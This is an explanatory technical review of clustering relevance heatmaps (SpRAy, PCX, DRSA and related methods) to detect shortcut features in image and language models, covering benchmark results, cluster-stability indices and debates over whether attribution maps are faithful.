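Switching from activity to relevance helped much more than switching from k-means to a mixture model. But relevance depends on which class score LRP starts from, so the relevance vectors may have included class information that the activity lacked. The test also treats each class as a known strategy, so it shows that the vectors can distinguish a cobra from a python. This is easier to check than whether they can distinguish two ways of recognising a cobra.

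Another experiment used the likelihood to detect images of unfamiliar kinds. For networks trained on photographs of 200 bird species, PCX had an average AUC of 98.0 percent, against 92.0 for the best of three established methods. Plain Euclidean distance to the prototypes gave 97.1, so the covariance matrices contributed little of the gain, as might be expected with only about 30 training images per species. The experiment used a single prototype per class, so it didn't test whether modeling several strategies helps. For networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an established method did slightly better than PCX.

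In the ImageNet class "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark laid over the photographs. Anders and colleagues had already reported this confounder, but PCX found it in the typical images of the class rather than in an outlying group. The class also had an outlying cluster of images showing cats sitting in cartons, where the network used the cats as evidence for a carton. These images got their own prototype when the researchers asked for more prototypes.

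Other prototypes revealed mislabeled images. The "tiger cat" class included tigers, and "passenger car", which should contain railway carriages, included buses. The classifier needs different features to recognize these images, so each prototype may well represent a real strategy, but the remedy is to correct the labels.

### Floods and cars seen from drones

In *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended PCX beyond classification. One of their networks marks which pixels of a drone photograph show flood water, and another draws boxes around cars. They computed one concept relevance vector for each flood mask or car box, so a photograph with five detected cars has five vectors. They fitted ten clusters for floods and four for cars.

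The flood prototypes included long channels of water, wide flooded plains and small floods in streets. The car prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars that made up 11 percent of the training examples. Heydari and colleagues conclude that the network had learned four strategies for detecting cars, but a mixture model with four clusters always returns four. They also took the relevance from the network's first layer, where channels usually detect simple colours and edges. Clustering relevance from a deeper layer might have grouped the white and dark cars together.

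The blurry group's average vector had a cosine similarity of −0.98 to the average over all cars, so it was almost the same pattern with the signs reversed. The researchers take this as a sign of poor data quality. Low confidence could also explain it. Detectors often convert scores to probabilities so that a negative score gives a probability below 50 percent. Because relevance is conserved, it adds up to a negative number for such a detection. The cluster might therefore reflect weak decisions based on much the same features as the others.

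In a validation photograph, the network mistook a window in a roof for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because the concept "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than in the closest prototype. A warning system should do this, but this is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how many mistakes or how many correct detections PCX flagged.

### Subspaces instead of groups of images

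SpRAy and PCX assign each image to one group, but a network can combine several cues in one decision. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), which divides each image's explanation instead. DRSA splits a hidden layer's activity into a few subspaces, each a set of directions that combine many channels. Every image then gets one heatmap per subspace, and these add up to its ordinary heatmap. For the class "basketball", four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

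The relevance of subspace *k* is

$$R_k = (U_k' a)'(U_k' c)$$

The list *a* contains the channels' activity, *c* contains their relevance per unit of activity, and the columns of $U_k$ are the directions in the subspace. For example, two channels with activity 2 and 1, each with a relevance of 2 per unit of activity, have relevance 4 and 2. If we replace them with one direction that combines them equally and another that measures their difference, the relevance becomes 6 and 0. The total is the same, but the cue that was spread over two channels now has one score.

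DRSA searches for directions using two kinds of average. Over images, it uses the square root of the mean square, which favors concentrated relevance, so (4, 0) counts as 2.83 and (2, 2) as 2. Over subspaces, it uses the squared mean of the square roots, which favors evenly spread relevance, so (4, 0) counts as 1 and (2, 2) as 2. Each subspace should therefore be highly relevant for some images, and none should end up with almost no relevance.

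Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with SpRAy on the carton watermark, using four DRSA subspaces and four SpRAy clusters of pixel heatmaps. They had identified one subspace as the watermark's from its heatmaps, and it separated images with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909. SpRAy's most discriminating cluster reached 0.842. The difference is modest and was measured on one class and one confounder. SpRAy might have done better with hidden-layer relevance, since DRSA also works on a hidden layer.

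DRSA also lets an analyst test a strategy without first labelling images. Chormai and colleagues put watermarks on a quarter of the test images from classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with cartons, such as crates and envelopes. Accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the watermark subspace's excess relevance from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points, which supports the interpretation of that subspace. A person still has to choose the number of subspaces and recognise the watermark in the heatmaps. DRSA doesn't list which images share a strategy, but one could cluster the images by their subspace scores.

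### Language models

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applies a similar idea to *circuits* in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on a task. Researchers usually average attribution scores over many examples and extract one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all the examples alike.

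Rai and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A single circuit found on the mixture reproduced 92 percent of the model's performance on addition and 70 percent on the box questions. Circuits found on each task separately hardly worked on the other task, so the mixed circuit probably combined two mechanisms, and averaging hid the difference between them much as it does with heatmaps.

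To address this, they cluster the examples first. For each example, they compute an attribution score for every connection between the model's components, up to about a million in the larger models. They find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 percent of the total and record only whether each connection is in it. They then reduce this list to 20 numbers and run k-means. Finally, they extract a circuit from each cluster and test it on new examples.

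Clustering separated different tasks perfectly in all three mixtures tested. Within a task, the researchers compared 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and with three. In seven pairs, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, which is good evidence of different mechanisms. Clustering put the two variants in different clusters in all seven. The clusters' circuits divided clearly between the variants in four of these pairs, compared with two for random groups. In the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

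The comparison with random groups would be useful for SpRAy too, because any division of a dataset produces groups whose averages differ somewhat. An analyst who tests clusters by editing images or the network could run the same test on random groups of the same size. Like SpRAy, the method has no settled way to assign new examples to a cluster.

### Does one channel mean one concept?

A concept relevance vector is easiest to read if each channel detects one thing. Dreyer et al. and Achtibat et al. both assume this for simplicity, but the work of Achtibat et al. contains a good counterexample. Channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 detected thin white strokes. It was relevant to watermarks in classes such as "safe", "mop" and "can opener", but also to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

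This mixture of meanings matters less when the analyst works class by class. Photographs of safes seldom contain whiskers, so high relevance for channel 361 in that class probably indicates a watermark. The ambiguity returns if a class contains both meanings. A photograph of a web and a watermarked photograph of a spider could have the same relevance in channel 361, and clustering could then separate them only by their relevance in other channels. CRP can help by showing where the relevance lies in each image.

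A concept can also be spread over several channels, which reduces its effect on the distances between vectors. If a watermark contributes a relevance of 1 through one channel, adding the watermark moves a vector by 1. If the same relevance is divided equally among four channels, the vector moves by only 0.5. A cue encoded in many channels therefore has less influence on the clusters, even when it matters just as much to the decision.

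Channels that appear redundant may still have different uses. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that activated on buttons. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. Merging these channels because their activity is similar would remove a distinction that the network uses.

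Pahde and colleagues compared single channels with directions that combine many channels, using each to rank images by how likely they were to contain an artefact, such as a ruler, plaster or pacemaker. The combined directions generally ranked the images better than the best single channel, although this depended on the layer. This is evidence against relying on one channel per concept. But fitting such a direction requires examples with and without the artefact, so this approach suits confounders that clustering has already revealed. DRSA finds directions without labels, and PCX can use other directions in place of channels.

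Sparse autoencoders are another way to separate mixed meanings. They represent a layer's activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active for any input, in the hope that each has one meaning. *From What to How* (2025) computes attribution scores for such features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and flags features that are unexpectedly predictive. In language models, *ADAG* (2026) and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cluster the features into larger units that are easier to label. These methods group or flag features, whereas SpRAy groups inputs. An analyst could still use the same attribution scores as concept relevance vectors.

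However, autoencoders can perform similarly without learning reproducible features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Since the distances between vectors depend on the features, a second autoencoder could produce different clusters from the same network and images. Training two autoencoders and checking whether the same images stay together would show whether a cluster depends on the choice of autoencoder.

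## Tests with known answers and sensitivity to settings

Many settings can change the clusters, including the autoencoder, grid size, number of neighbours, network layer and clustering algorithm. An analyst usually chooses them without knowing which confounder to expect. Repeating the analysis with other settings shows how much the clusters depend on these choices, but checking whether the clusters are right requires images with known confounders.

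The 2019 results changed little when Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the 0-or-1 links with distances, or pooled the PASCAL heatmaps to grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 or 50 × 50 cells instead of 20 × 20.

This is reassuring about the confounders they found, but those were coarse. On a 5 × 5 grid, each cell covers 96 × 72 pixels of a 480 × 360 photograph, so a source tag in the corner still falls mostly in or next to the corner cell, and the padding along the top of an aeroplane picture takes up more than a third of the top row. A confounder close to the object might disappear at that resolution. The researchers also judged the similarity of the results by eye and didn't count how many tagged photographs ended up in the tag clusters, so the checks show that the clusters were consistent but not how accurate or complete they were.

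### Five datasets with recorded confounders

Delzer and Bender carried out the stricter test in April 2026. They used five sets of images in which every image had a label for its class and another for its confounder:

| Dataset | What the classifier should use | Confounder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether the person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
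| CelebA Blond | Whether the person has blond hair | The person's gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells in an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four sets came in two versions of 1,000 images, split equally between two classes. In the symmetric version, each class had 490 images with its usual confounder and ten with the opposite one. For example, 490 of the non-smiling faces had a faint watermark and ten had a bold one, while the smiling faces had the reverse. In the asymmetric version, the confounder divided one class into two groups of 250, and only the other class had ten exceptions. Follicles, a real medical collection of 1,507 images, was too small to resample, so the researchers kept its original proportions.

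They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, from scratch on each of the nine versions. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5 percent of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of class and confounder, its accuracy was 51.1 percent overall and 1.8 percent on the worst combination. A network that used only the background would score 50 percent overall and 0 percent on the worst combination, so this one had learned to use almost nothing but the background.

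The Blond networks relied less on their confounder. The symmetric one averaged 72.7 percent over the four combinations and scored 38.2 percent on the worst. The clusters should reflect what the network used, which can differ from what the recorded labels describe in an image. So if a network makes little use of gender, its heatmaps needn't separate men from women.

### How well the labels matched

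Delzer and Bender computed relevance with CRP, clustered it within each class, and used the clusters to label every image by its confounder. For each class that had a smaller group, the table below gives their results on that group. The numbers of correct labels and the last column are calculated from the percentages and group sizes in the paper.

| Version | Smaller group | True size | Number SpRAy assigned | Correct among those assigned | Share of the true group found |
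| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 100% |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 (81.8%) | 90% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 90% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 (20.0%) | 60% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 (58.3%) | 70% |
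| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 (72.7%) | 80% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 (81.8%) | 90% |
| Follicles | Primordial, large | 125 | 92 | 70 (76.1%) | 56% |
| Follicles | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 (63.4%) | 81% |

The paper's accuracy figure is the share of images SpRAy put in a group that belong there. It doesn't measure how much of the true group SpRAy found. Among the non-smiling faces, SpRAy assigned 30 to the bold-watermark group. Six of those (20 percent) were correct, and the other 24 had faint watermarks. Ten non-smiling faces had bold watermarks in total, so SpRAy missed four.

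The percentages for the large groups make SpRAy's clustering look much better than it was. Of the 470 non-smiling faces that SpRAy labelled as having a faint watermark, 99.1 percent had one. But giving all 500 non-smiling faces that label, without any clustering, would have been right 98 percent of the time. SpRAy's labels were right for 472 of the 500, or 94.4 percent.

The researchers got no usable labels for either version of Blond, for asymmetric Smiling, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. One passage in the paper lists symmetric Smiling as a failure instead of asymmetric Smiling, but the tables have Smiling results only for the symmetric version.

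Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy is reliable only when the confounder is simple and clearly separable. The pattern across datasets fits this conclusion, but the numbers are small. Finding six of ten exceptions is compatible with a long-run rate of about 26 to 88 percent, and finding nine of ten with a rate of about 55 to nearly 100 percent. The results clearly distinguish Squares from Blond, but they don't establish the order of the datasets in between.

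The Follicles results need more caution. The paper's results table lists 660 clustered images showing large growing follicles, but the paper's description of the data gives only 459 in the whole collection. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same data, also gives 459. The percentages in the results table match its group sizes, so the error may be in which set of images the table describes.

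### Two equal groups that SpRAy did not separate

Delzer and Bender consider the small size of the groups the most important explanation for the errors, but the healthy tissue in asymmetric Camelyon17 suggests it isn't the only one. The two hospitals contributed 250 images each, yet only about 332 of the 494 labels in the results table (67 percent) were correct, and guessing would give about 50 percent. In the cancerous tissue of the same version, there were only ten exceptions, and SpRAy found nine of them.

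A possible reason is that the network used colour together with other features. It averaged 75.4 percent over the four combinations of class and hospital, compared with 55.3 percent for the symmetric version, so it relied less heavily on colour. If many decisions combined colour with other features, the heatmaps would form a continuum with no clear boundary between the hospitals. The colour difference is also often subtle.

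Squares shares two of the features that might explain the poor results on Smiling. Its confounder is also continuous, with the boundary between "dark" and "bright" set at 0.5, and its smallest groups also have ten members. Neither feature alone can therefore explain the failures. The Smiling watermark covers a small corner and can blend into whatever is behind it, while the background in Squares fills most of the image.

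### Layer, neighbours and eigenvectors

The choice of network layer affected the labels more than any other setting Delzer and Bender tried. On symmetric Squares, layer 6 worked better than layer 12, the last one before the output. They had expected deep layers to work best, because those tend to represent complex concepts such as whole objects. With relevance from layer 6, the images formed two groups, one with bright backgrounds and one with dark. With layer 12, the larger group broke into pieces and the arrangement followed brightness less closely.

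For these 64 × 64 images, layer 6 has 128 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, while layer 12 has one value for each of 512 channels. The researchers suggest that early layers represent brightness more distinctly. The last or second-to-last layer before the output usually gave the best results for Follicles, symmetric Smiling and asymmetric Camelyon17.

Most of these results fit a rule of using early layers for simple confounders and late layers for complex ones. The rule would be hard to apply because the analyst doesn't yet know the confounder, so can't judge how simple it is. Running SpRAy on several layers and inspecting every map is slower but avoids that guess.

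The number of eigenvectors is a similar choice. Delzer and Bender suggest that a few may be enough to isolate one dominant confounder, but that a confounder made up of several features may need more. Gender in the Blond images is one such confounder, since a network could recognise it from beards, make-up, hairstyles or face shape. Delzer and Bender do not give separate scores for different numbers of eigenvectors, so the size of this effect is unknown.

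They also don't report how many neighbours they linked to each heatmap, which matters a great deal for groups of ten. Such a group can be disconnected from the other heatmaps under the log(*n*) rule, which gives *k* = 6 for a class of 500, but not with CoRelAy's default of ten neighbours. criticaldata advises against using SpRAy with very few samples, because spectral clustering becomes unstable. The size of the smallest group may matter as much as the total number of samples.

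### Automatic clusters and outlines drawn by hand

The labels in the table came from clusters that the researchers outlined by hand on t-SNE and UMAP maps in ViRelAy. Running k-means, agglomerative clustering or HDBSCAN on the spectral embedding almost never gave usable labels, though DBSCAN occasionally did. For the bright squares in symmetric Squares, the two groups were easy to see on the map, but of the four methods only DBSCAN produced clusters that roughly matched the recorded backgrounds.

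Delzer and Bender suspect that the extreme difference in group sizes caused these failures. That explanation is plausible for k-means, which tends to split a large group before it separates a small one. HDBSCAN's failure is more surprising because it is supposed to cope with groups of different density. Its minimum cluster size setting could be responsible, but the paper doesn't examine this.

The table therefore measures how well SpRAy and a person did together. An analyst who ran CoRelAy with its default k-means and never looked at a heatmap would probably have done much worse.

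Outlining clusters by hand makes the choice of map more important. The researchers got their best results with t-SNE perplexities between 10 and 70 and UMAP neighbourhoods of 5 to 60. Within those ranges, groups that were separate on one map were usually separate on the other. UMAP drew sharper boundaries but often split the larger group into several clusters. Someone who didn't know how many groups to expect could mistake these for separate strategies. t-SNE tended to arrange the images smoothly by the value of the confounder, which represents a continuous confounder more faithfully but leaves no obvious place to draw a boundary.

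### Clear heatmaps and useful heatmaps

The settings of the attribution method had a less predictable effect. Easy-to-interpret heatmaps didn't necessarily produce useful clusters on the face images, and heatmaps of lower visual quality often clustered very well on Squares. Delzer and Bender conclude that clustering depends on whether heatmaps are consistent within a group and different between groups.

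This is plausible because how good a heatmap looks and how far it is from other heatmaps depend on different things. A consistent error, such as a stripe that appears in every heatmap, makes the heatmaps uglier but adds nothing to the distances between them. A crisp outline of every face can look informative but add large distances unrelated to the watermark. Choosing an attribution method by how a few heatmaps look is therefore unreliable. Comparing the clusters from two or three methods would be better.

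Delzer and Bender also compared raw relevance scores with downsampled scores and scores averaged within each channel. They don't report the results separately, so their work neither confirms nor contradicts the 2019 finding about grid size.

### A black bar and a coloured background

In two cases, SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the recorded confounder. A few Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar over part of the picture. In the healthy class of the symmetric version, these images stood out more than the ten from the rarer hospital, and the researchers couldn't label the images by colour cast. In Blond, faces were often arranged in the maps by background colour instead of gender.

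Small samples make such accidental correlations likely. The hospital with the black bars supplied 490 of the healthy images but only ten of the cancerous ones. If 2 percent of its images had a bar, about ten healthy images would have one, and there would be an 82 percent chance that no cancerous image did. If none did, every image with a bar would show healthy tissue, as was the case in the actual data.

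The scoring counts both cases as failures, but either could be the discovery of a second confounder. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background colour, and they left further tests for later work. Painting over the bar and running the network again would show whether the bar affected the decision. A bar could also change the heatmap without serving as evidence, by hiding tissue that would otherwise have received relevance.

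Methods that cluster image features instead of relevance have a related problem. *SAGE* (2026) groups images by their CLIP features, and the groups again match the recorded misleading features imperfectly. For a set of cats and dogs photographed with furniture or bicycles, the paper suggests that differences between the animals may compete with differences between the backgrounds.

### How hard and how generous the test was

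Ten exceptions among 500 images are hard to find. About a fifth of the PASCAL horse photographs carried a source tag, ten times that share, and the tag was either present or absent. But SpRAy is meant to find rare confounders too, so it is fair to include a test this difficult.

The choice of images may also have made the task harder, because eight of the ten exceptions in each group were training images. In most versions, the network classified every training image correctly, including these exceptions, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. If it recognised each exception by some accidental detail, the eight heatmaps might have little in common. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by clustering heatmaps of test images.

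Labelling every image is also harder than noticing a confounder. In the symmetric versions, nearly every image in a class had the usual confounder, so a handful of heatmaps could have revealed the network's reliance on the watermark, but SpRAy had to find the exceptions. Even in its worst group, six of the 30 faces had bold watermarks, ten times the proportion in the whole class. Someone inspecting those faces might well notice the watermarks, although the labels would be too inaccurate to use without correction.

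In other respects, the test favored SpRAy, because Delzer and Bender knew the confounder and had the correct labels while they searched through layers, eigenvectors and maps. For some datasets, they found acceptable clusters only after extensive tuning, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. Their figures are therefore closer to the best that SpRAy can do on these images than to what an analyst should expect. In a fairer test, researchers would choose the settings on some datasets and score the clusters on others, or give the maps to someone who doesn't know the confounder.

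The researchers also had some interest in the outcome. Both helped develop a rival method for correcting models, described by Bender and colleagues, that needs no confounder labels. In the 2026 comparison, correction methods that need these labels usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. The researchers put effort into tuning SpRAy, so deliberate neglect is unlikely. Replication by another group would still be valuable, especially since they trained only one network per version and used a single architecture.

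### Measuring agreement without known labels

In practice, analysts seldom have correct labels, but they can still check whether the clusters are reproducible. The stability methods that help to choose the number of clusters also work for this check, and *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) describes versions that alter the data slightly instead of sampling it.

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 2 in the next. The *Rand index* therefore compares two runs using pairs of heatmaps. It is the share of pairs that both runs put in the same cluster or both runs put in different clusters.

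Suppose one run divides the six example heatmaps into {$h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$} and {$h_4$, $h_5$, $h_6$}, and another moves $h_4$ into the first group. The 15 pairs divide as follows:

| | Together in the second run | Apart in the second run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together in the first run | 4 | 2 |
| Apart in the first run | 3 | 6 |

The runs agree on 4 + 6 = 10 pairs, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for it, using the formula given in *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024):

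$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

RI is the Rand index, and $E[\text{RI}]$ is its average when heatmaps are assigned at random to clusters of the same sizes. In the example, that average is 0.51, so the ARI is (0.67 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.32. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and 0 for chance agreement. Moving one heatmap has a large effect here because there are only six.

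The correction matters even more for rare groups. Suppose two runs each separate ten heatmaps from a class of 500, and the two sets of ten don't overlap. The Rand index is 0.92, because nearly all pairs of heatmaps fall inside the large group in both runs. The ARI is −0.02, which correctly reflects the lack of agreement about the small group.

### When the index misses a small group

The ARI can be high even when a rare group has been lost. Fränti (2026) warns that it mainly reflects the largest clusters when sizes are unequal (*How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*). Suppose one run divides 500 heatmaps into groups of 245, 245 and 10, and the next merges the ten into one of the large groups. The ARI between the two runs is 0.96, even though the merge removed the only group that might have revealed a confounder.

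*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) recommends a different index, adjusted mutual information, when a reference clustering is unbalanced and has small clusters. This index measures how much a heatmap's cluster in one run reveals about its cluster in the other. Using it barely helps in this example, since its value is still about 0.94.

Adjusted mutual information is more sensitive than the adjusted Rand index (ARI) when small clusters mix with each other. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 items in one cluster of 800 and two of 100. If the two small clusters swap half their members, the ARI is still 0.96, but adjusted mutual information falls to about 0.78.

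A more direct solution is to check each small cluster separately. The Jaccard index, one of the measures Fränti reviews, divides the number of heatmaps two clusters share by the number that belong to either. The closest match for the lost group of ten is the merged cluster of 255, so its index is only 10/255, or about 0.04, which shows that the group was lost.

### A checking routine

An analyst could combine these measures in the following way:

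1. Choose a baseline analysis and record every setting, including the random seeds.
2. Change one setting at a time. For a class of 500, this could mean grids of 10 × 10 and 50 × 50, values of *k* from 4 to 12, an early and a late layer, and several seeds for k-means and the maps.
3. Compute the ARI between each new clustering and the baseline.
4. For every small cluster of interest, find its best match in each run and compute the Jaccard index.
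5. Repeat the analysis on random subsets, comparing only the heatmaps that both runs include.
6. Inspect small clusters that appear in only some of the runs, since the baseline may have missed a confounder.

If the analyst outlines clusters by hand, a second person should outline them independently. The ARI between the two sets of labels measures how much the result depends on personal judgement. Delzer and Bender acknowledge this dependence as a limitation of their own labels.

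How to interpret a disagreement depends on which setting caused it. Changing the seed should leave the clusters nearly the same, because the network and images haven't changed. Clusters can legitimately differ between layers, since one layer may separate images by brightness and another by object shape. A group of ten should disappear when *k* reaches ten, so its absence at *k* = 12 isn't evidence against it.

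Taking a subset can also, by chance, leave too few members of a rare group for it to stand apart. When *k* is 6, a group needs at least seven members. If each run keeps 80 percent of the heatmaps, a group of ten will fall below seven about one time in eight. Keeping 90 or 95 percent makes this less likely.

*ERICA* (2026) summarises many runs with one score for each cluster, based on how often each item falls in its most frequent cluster after the clusters are matched across runs. In one of its examples, a cluster's only item falls there in two thirds of the runs and in a neighbouring cluster in the rest, so the cluster scores 0.67. Another cluster, whose two items never move, scores 1. The black-bar images in Camelyon17 could score just as highly, because reproducibility doesn't depend on whether a cluster matches the confounder the analyst had in mind.

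## What a cluster does and does not show about a strategy

A cluster can reappear in every run and still reveal little about how the classifier works. Suppose SpRAy groups 60 horse photographs whose heatmaps all have their relevance on a source tag. Concluding that the classifier recognises these horses by the tag takes four premises:

1. The heatmaps reflect what the model used.
2. Similar heatmaps mean that the model used the same feature.
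3. The cluster is not a product of the settings.
4. Changing the feature changes the output.

Varying the grid, the number of neighbours, the layer and the random seeds tests the third premise. It can't support the others, because an error built into every heatmap will reappear in every run.

### Do the heatmaps reflect what the model used?

The best-known doubts about heatmaps date from 2018 to 2020. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heatmaps changed when a trained network's weights were replaced with random ones, starting at the output. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative values on the way back, hardly did, even though the network could no longer classify anything. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

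Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same fault in several LRP rules and explained it mathematically. Under the rule that counts only positive contributions, every layer hands relevance down in non-negative shares. Over many layers, these shares mix until the starting point no longer matters. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second, while the second sends 40 and 60 percent. The share that reaches the first neuron at the bottom is then:

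| Layers passed | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the heatmaps for the two classes are almost identical. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron sends 140 and −40 percent and the second sends −20 and 120 percent, each layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 1.6 instead of 0.3.

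On VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one picture. The rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1 had the same problem, but the basic LRP rule didn't. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the 2 and −1 weighting for the PASCAL network and the positive-only rule for most layers of the Atari networks. Tinauer and colleagues also used the positive-only rule for the brain scans in the skull-stripping study. The argument doesn't apply to the source-tag result, because the Fisher vector classifier has no long chain of layers.

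A common compromise uses the basic rule in the last, fully connected layers and one of the other rules in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues found that, with this compromise on VGG-16, the later layers could rescale whole regions of the heatmap but couldn't change the detail within them. That may be enough for SpRAy, since pooling discards the detail anyway. On ResNet-50, the compromise didn't solve the problem. Relevance taken from a late hidden layer should be less affected because it has passed through fewer layers.

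Several of LRP's developers replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). They proved that pure noise scores extremely well on the randomisation test, so the test favours noisy methods. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. When the developers blurred image regions in order of relevance, LRP predicted the effect on the output better than gradient methods did.

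This answers the randomisation test well, but it is less convincing for the cat and spaniel example, where the network was intact and only the class changed. Guided Backpropagation also did well on the blurring test. Binder and colleagues treat this as evidence against the randomisation test, but it could equally mean that any map that highlights the conspicuous parts of a picture does well on the blurring test.

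### Heatmaps made to order

A model's behaviour on real data also doesn't determine its heatmaps. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income. Taxes are always 0.4 × income, so the bank can add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes), which is always zero, without changing any score. For an applicant with a gender value of 1 and an income of 1, the contributions change as follows:

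| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | 1.0 |
| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1.0 |

Gender affects the decision as much as before but barely appears in the explanation. The same paper describes retraining image networks to produce a chosen heatmap while keeping their outputs, which worked for LRP too. If someone used the same target heatmap for every image, SpRAy could have no differences to cluster by. Ordinary training doesn't try to control the heatmaps, so this matters mostly for audits of a model whose owner has something to hide.

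### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent results for LRP are fairly good when researchers choose its rules carefully. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) masked genes in order of relevance and found LRP the most faithful method on all three models tested. The researchers used the same evaluation to choose LRP's rules for each model, which probably improved its score. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends that analysts justify their choice of rule for each layer.

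*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) tests average heatmaps for networks trained on brain-wave recordings. It ranks the recording channels by an average heatmap and removes them in the same order from every example in the test set. With averaged gradient-times-input maps, the result was barely better than with a random order. An analyst using SpRAy could test the average heatmap of each cluster in the same way.

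Recent criticism of attribution methods no longer centres on randomisation. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions depend mainly on the visual structure of an image, not on the associations the model has learned. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) cites earlier tests in which edge detectors sometimes beat attribution methods at locating the shapes that defined the class. Both papers emphasise *suppressor variables*, which carry no information about the class but help a model cancel noise.

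Suppose one patch of a photograph measures signal plus lighting, a second measures lighting alone, and the model subtracts the second from the first. With a signal of 3, the two patches contribute 5 and −2 when the lighting is 2, and 9 and −6 when it is 6. The output is 3 both times, but the Euclidean distance between the heatmaps is about 5.7. If half the photographs came from a bright room and half from a dim one, SpRAy could find two clusters, and the second patch would look like a confounder.

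The model uses the second patch, since blanking it in the dim room would change the output from 3 to 5. The heatmap would therefore pass a removal test for faithfulness, which is why *Feature salience* considers such tests unsuitable for detecting shortcuts. Much of the dispute over calling such a heatmap wrong is about whether heatmaps should show what the model uses or what is informative about the class. SpRAy's first premise requires only that they show what the model uses, but that is not enough to call a cluster a Clever Hans strategy.

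*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets heatmaps from modified backpropagation rules as showing which input information went into a decision, not as scores for each input. Under that interpretation, the heatmaps would still be useful for clustering, but the size and sign of a pixel's relevance would mean less.

### What unfaithful heatmaps would do to clusters

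If heatmaps mostly traced visual structure, SpRAy would tend to cluster photographs by how they look. Photographs with a tag could then form a cluster even if the model ignored the tag.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of false alarm in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some networks to rely on a planted tag and others not to, then scored how similar each heatmap was to a map of the tag alone, with 1 meaning identical. On photographs of dogs, the four attribution methods they tested scored 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that used the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it. The measure may overstate similarity for both groups, because a map of a small tag is blank almost everywhere. They did not test LRP.

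The 2019 results are more encouraging. The PASCAL network's heatmaps for horses formed no tag group, even though the photographs were the same. The aeroplane borders are even better evidence, because the heatmaps gave high relevance to a smooth blue band that an edge detector would leave blank.

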